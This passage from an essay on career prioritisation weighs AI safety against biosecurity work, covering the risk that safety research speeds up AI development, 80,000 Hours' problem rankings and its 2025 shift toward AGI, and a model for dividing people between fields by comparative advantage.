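The model assumes that more work always lowers the risk. A commenter on Taylor's post doubted this. They worried about false reassurance and dangerous publications, and thought researchers had career incentives to contribute to both. Safety work might also fix small failures that would otherwise have frightened people into preventing larger ones.

The most serious worry is that safety work speeds up AI development. The writer Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the largest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was to help bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy didn't endorse the claim but thought the community had not faced up to the possibility.

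Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 10,000 people are developing the most advanced AI, progress is proportional to their number, and each extra year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Someone who joins them for five years makes dangerous AI arrive about four hours sooner, which raises the risk by five in a million. If a safety researcher's work is as useful for building AI as a developer's, it raises the risk by the same amount, and the benefit in the table falls from 7.2 to 2.2 in a million. If the work is only a tenth as useful for building AI, the harm is 0.5 in a million and hardly affects the choice.

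Rare, large effects are more troubling. If concern about safety led someone to found a company that brought dangerous AI forward by a month, the risk would rise by more than 800 in a million, cancelling the work of about 115 safety researchers. This gives newcomers a reason to look closely at what a job involves. 80,000 Hours (2025) lists working at an AI company as a role where a person could accidentally do a lot of harm.

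Biosecurity has similar dangers. Searching for overlooked threats led scientists to recognise the danger of mirror life, but a similar search could show an attacker what to build. Work on masks and air filters carries little of this risk, so a cautious person might prefer it to pathogen research, just as they might prefer some kinds of alignment work to others.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks the problems

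80,000 Hours judges a problem by its scale, how neglected it is and how solvable it is, which correspond roughly to R, N and d in the doubling model. It currently ranks losing control of advanced AI, people using AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics as the top three problems, and calls them "nearly tied". It adds that the right person might do even more good by pioneering a newer issue, such as the moral status of digital minds.

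In its profile of pandemics, 80,000 Hours guesses that they are somewhat less pressing than AI but "probably not massively less pressing". It thinks AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, but that biosecurity is easier to make progress on. With a gap that small, personal fit can decide which problem someone should work on. 80,000 Hours says that someone with a background in biology, or much more motivation to work on pandemics, could do more good there even if the risk is lower.

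80,000 Hours no longer includes community building or global priorities research in its ranking of problems. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* explains that these are ways of tackling other problems, and that people found it confusing to see them ranked alongside those problems. The organisation still recommends both as careers. Its list can help someone choose between alignment and biosecurity, but not between alignment and community building or global priorities research.

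In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to put its active effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI first since 2016, so the decision changed how it used its staff, not what it considered most important. Its main reasons were that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, that there was still time to influence it before laws and norms were fixed, and that the organisation was well placed to help more people do so. These reasons concern timing or what extra work could achieve, and none depends on how large the far future is.

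The organisation admitted that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off, and said that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI. It advises an experienced economist to look for ways to apply economics to AI or pandemics instead of retraining as a biologist, and says that an excellent opportunity on a second-tier problem beats a mediocre one on a top problem. But it warns against ruling out a big change too early. Neel Nanda, for example, studied mathematics, expected to go into finance and didn't think he could work on AI safety. He tried several internships and now leads a research team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models.

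### One person's next step and a whole community's plan

Advice that is right for one person can be wrong if many people follow it. In the original example, 1,000 people work on AI and 200 on biosecurity, and the next person does twice as much good in AI. If 2,000 more people choose AI for that reason, it will have 3,000 people while biosecurity still has 200, and one more person would then do 1.5 times as much good in biosecurity.

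A community that could assign everyone would keep moving people until an extra worker did equal good in each field. In the doubling model, this happens when the number of people in each field is proportional to R × d. With risks of 10% and 1% and the same d, the ideal ratio is ten people in AI to one in biosecurity. The example starts at five to one, so the next 1,000 people should all go into AI. After that, about one in eleven should go into biosecurity. With Ord's risks of 10% and 3%, the ideal ratio is 3.3 to one. If we count only specialists, the current ratio is about seven to one, so the next 170 people should all choose biosecurity.

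Differences in skill complicate the plan. Imagine that Ana would produce 10 units in alignment and 8 in biosecurity, while Ben would produce 6 in alignment and 2 in biosecurity. Both would produce more in alignment, but if each field has only one job, putting Ana in alignment and Ben in biosecurity yields 12 units, while the reverse yields 14. Ana should take the biosecurity job because she gives up less by switching than Ben would. Economists call this comparative advantage. It is the right choice only if Ben will take the alignment job. If alignment has room for both of them and nobody is coordinating, Ana does more good by choosing alignment.

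The same tension appeared in responses to 80,000 Hours' change of direction. One commenter thought the new focus was valuable but regretted losing an adviser that covered many causes. The commenter argued that the world would need experts in nuclear and biological risks even if AGI were five years away. A staff member agreed that this work remained very important, but replied that the organisation had to decide how to use its own staff and website, and that their next efforts would do most good on AI. Both could be right, because the commenter was considering the needs of the whole community, while the staff member was explaining what one organisation should do next. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that its change would leave other areas more neglected, and suggested that somebody start an organisation to advise on careers in biosecurity and nuclear security.
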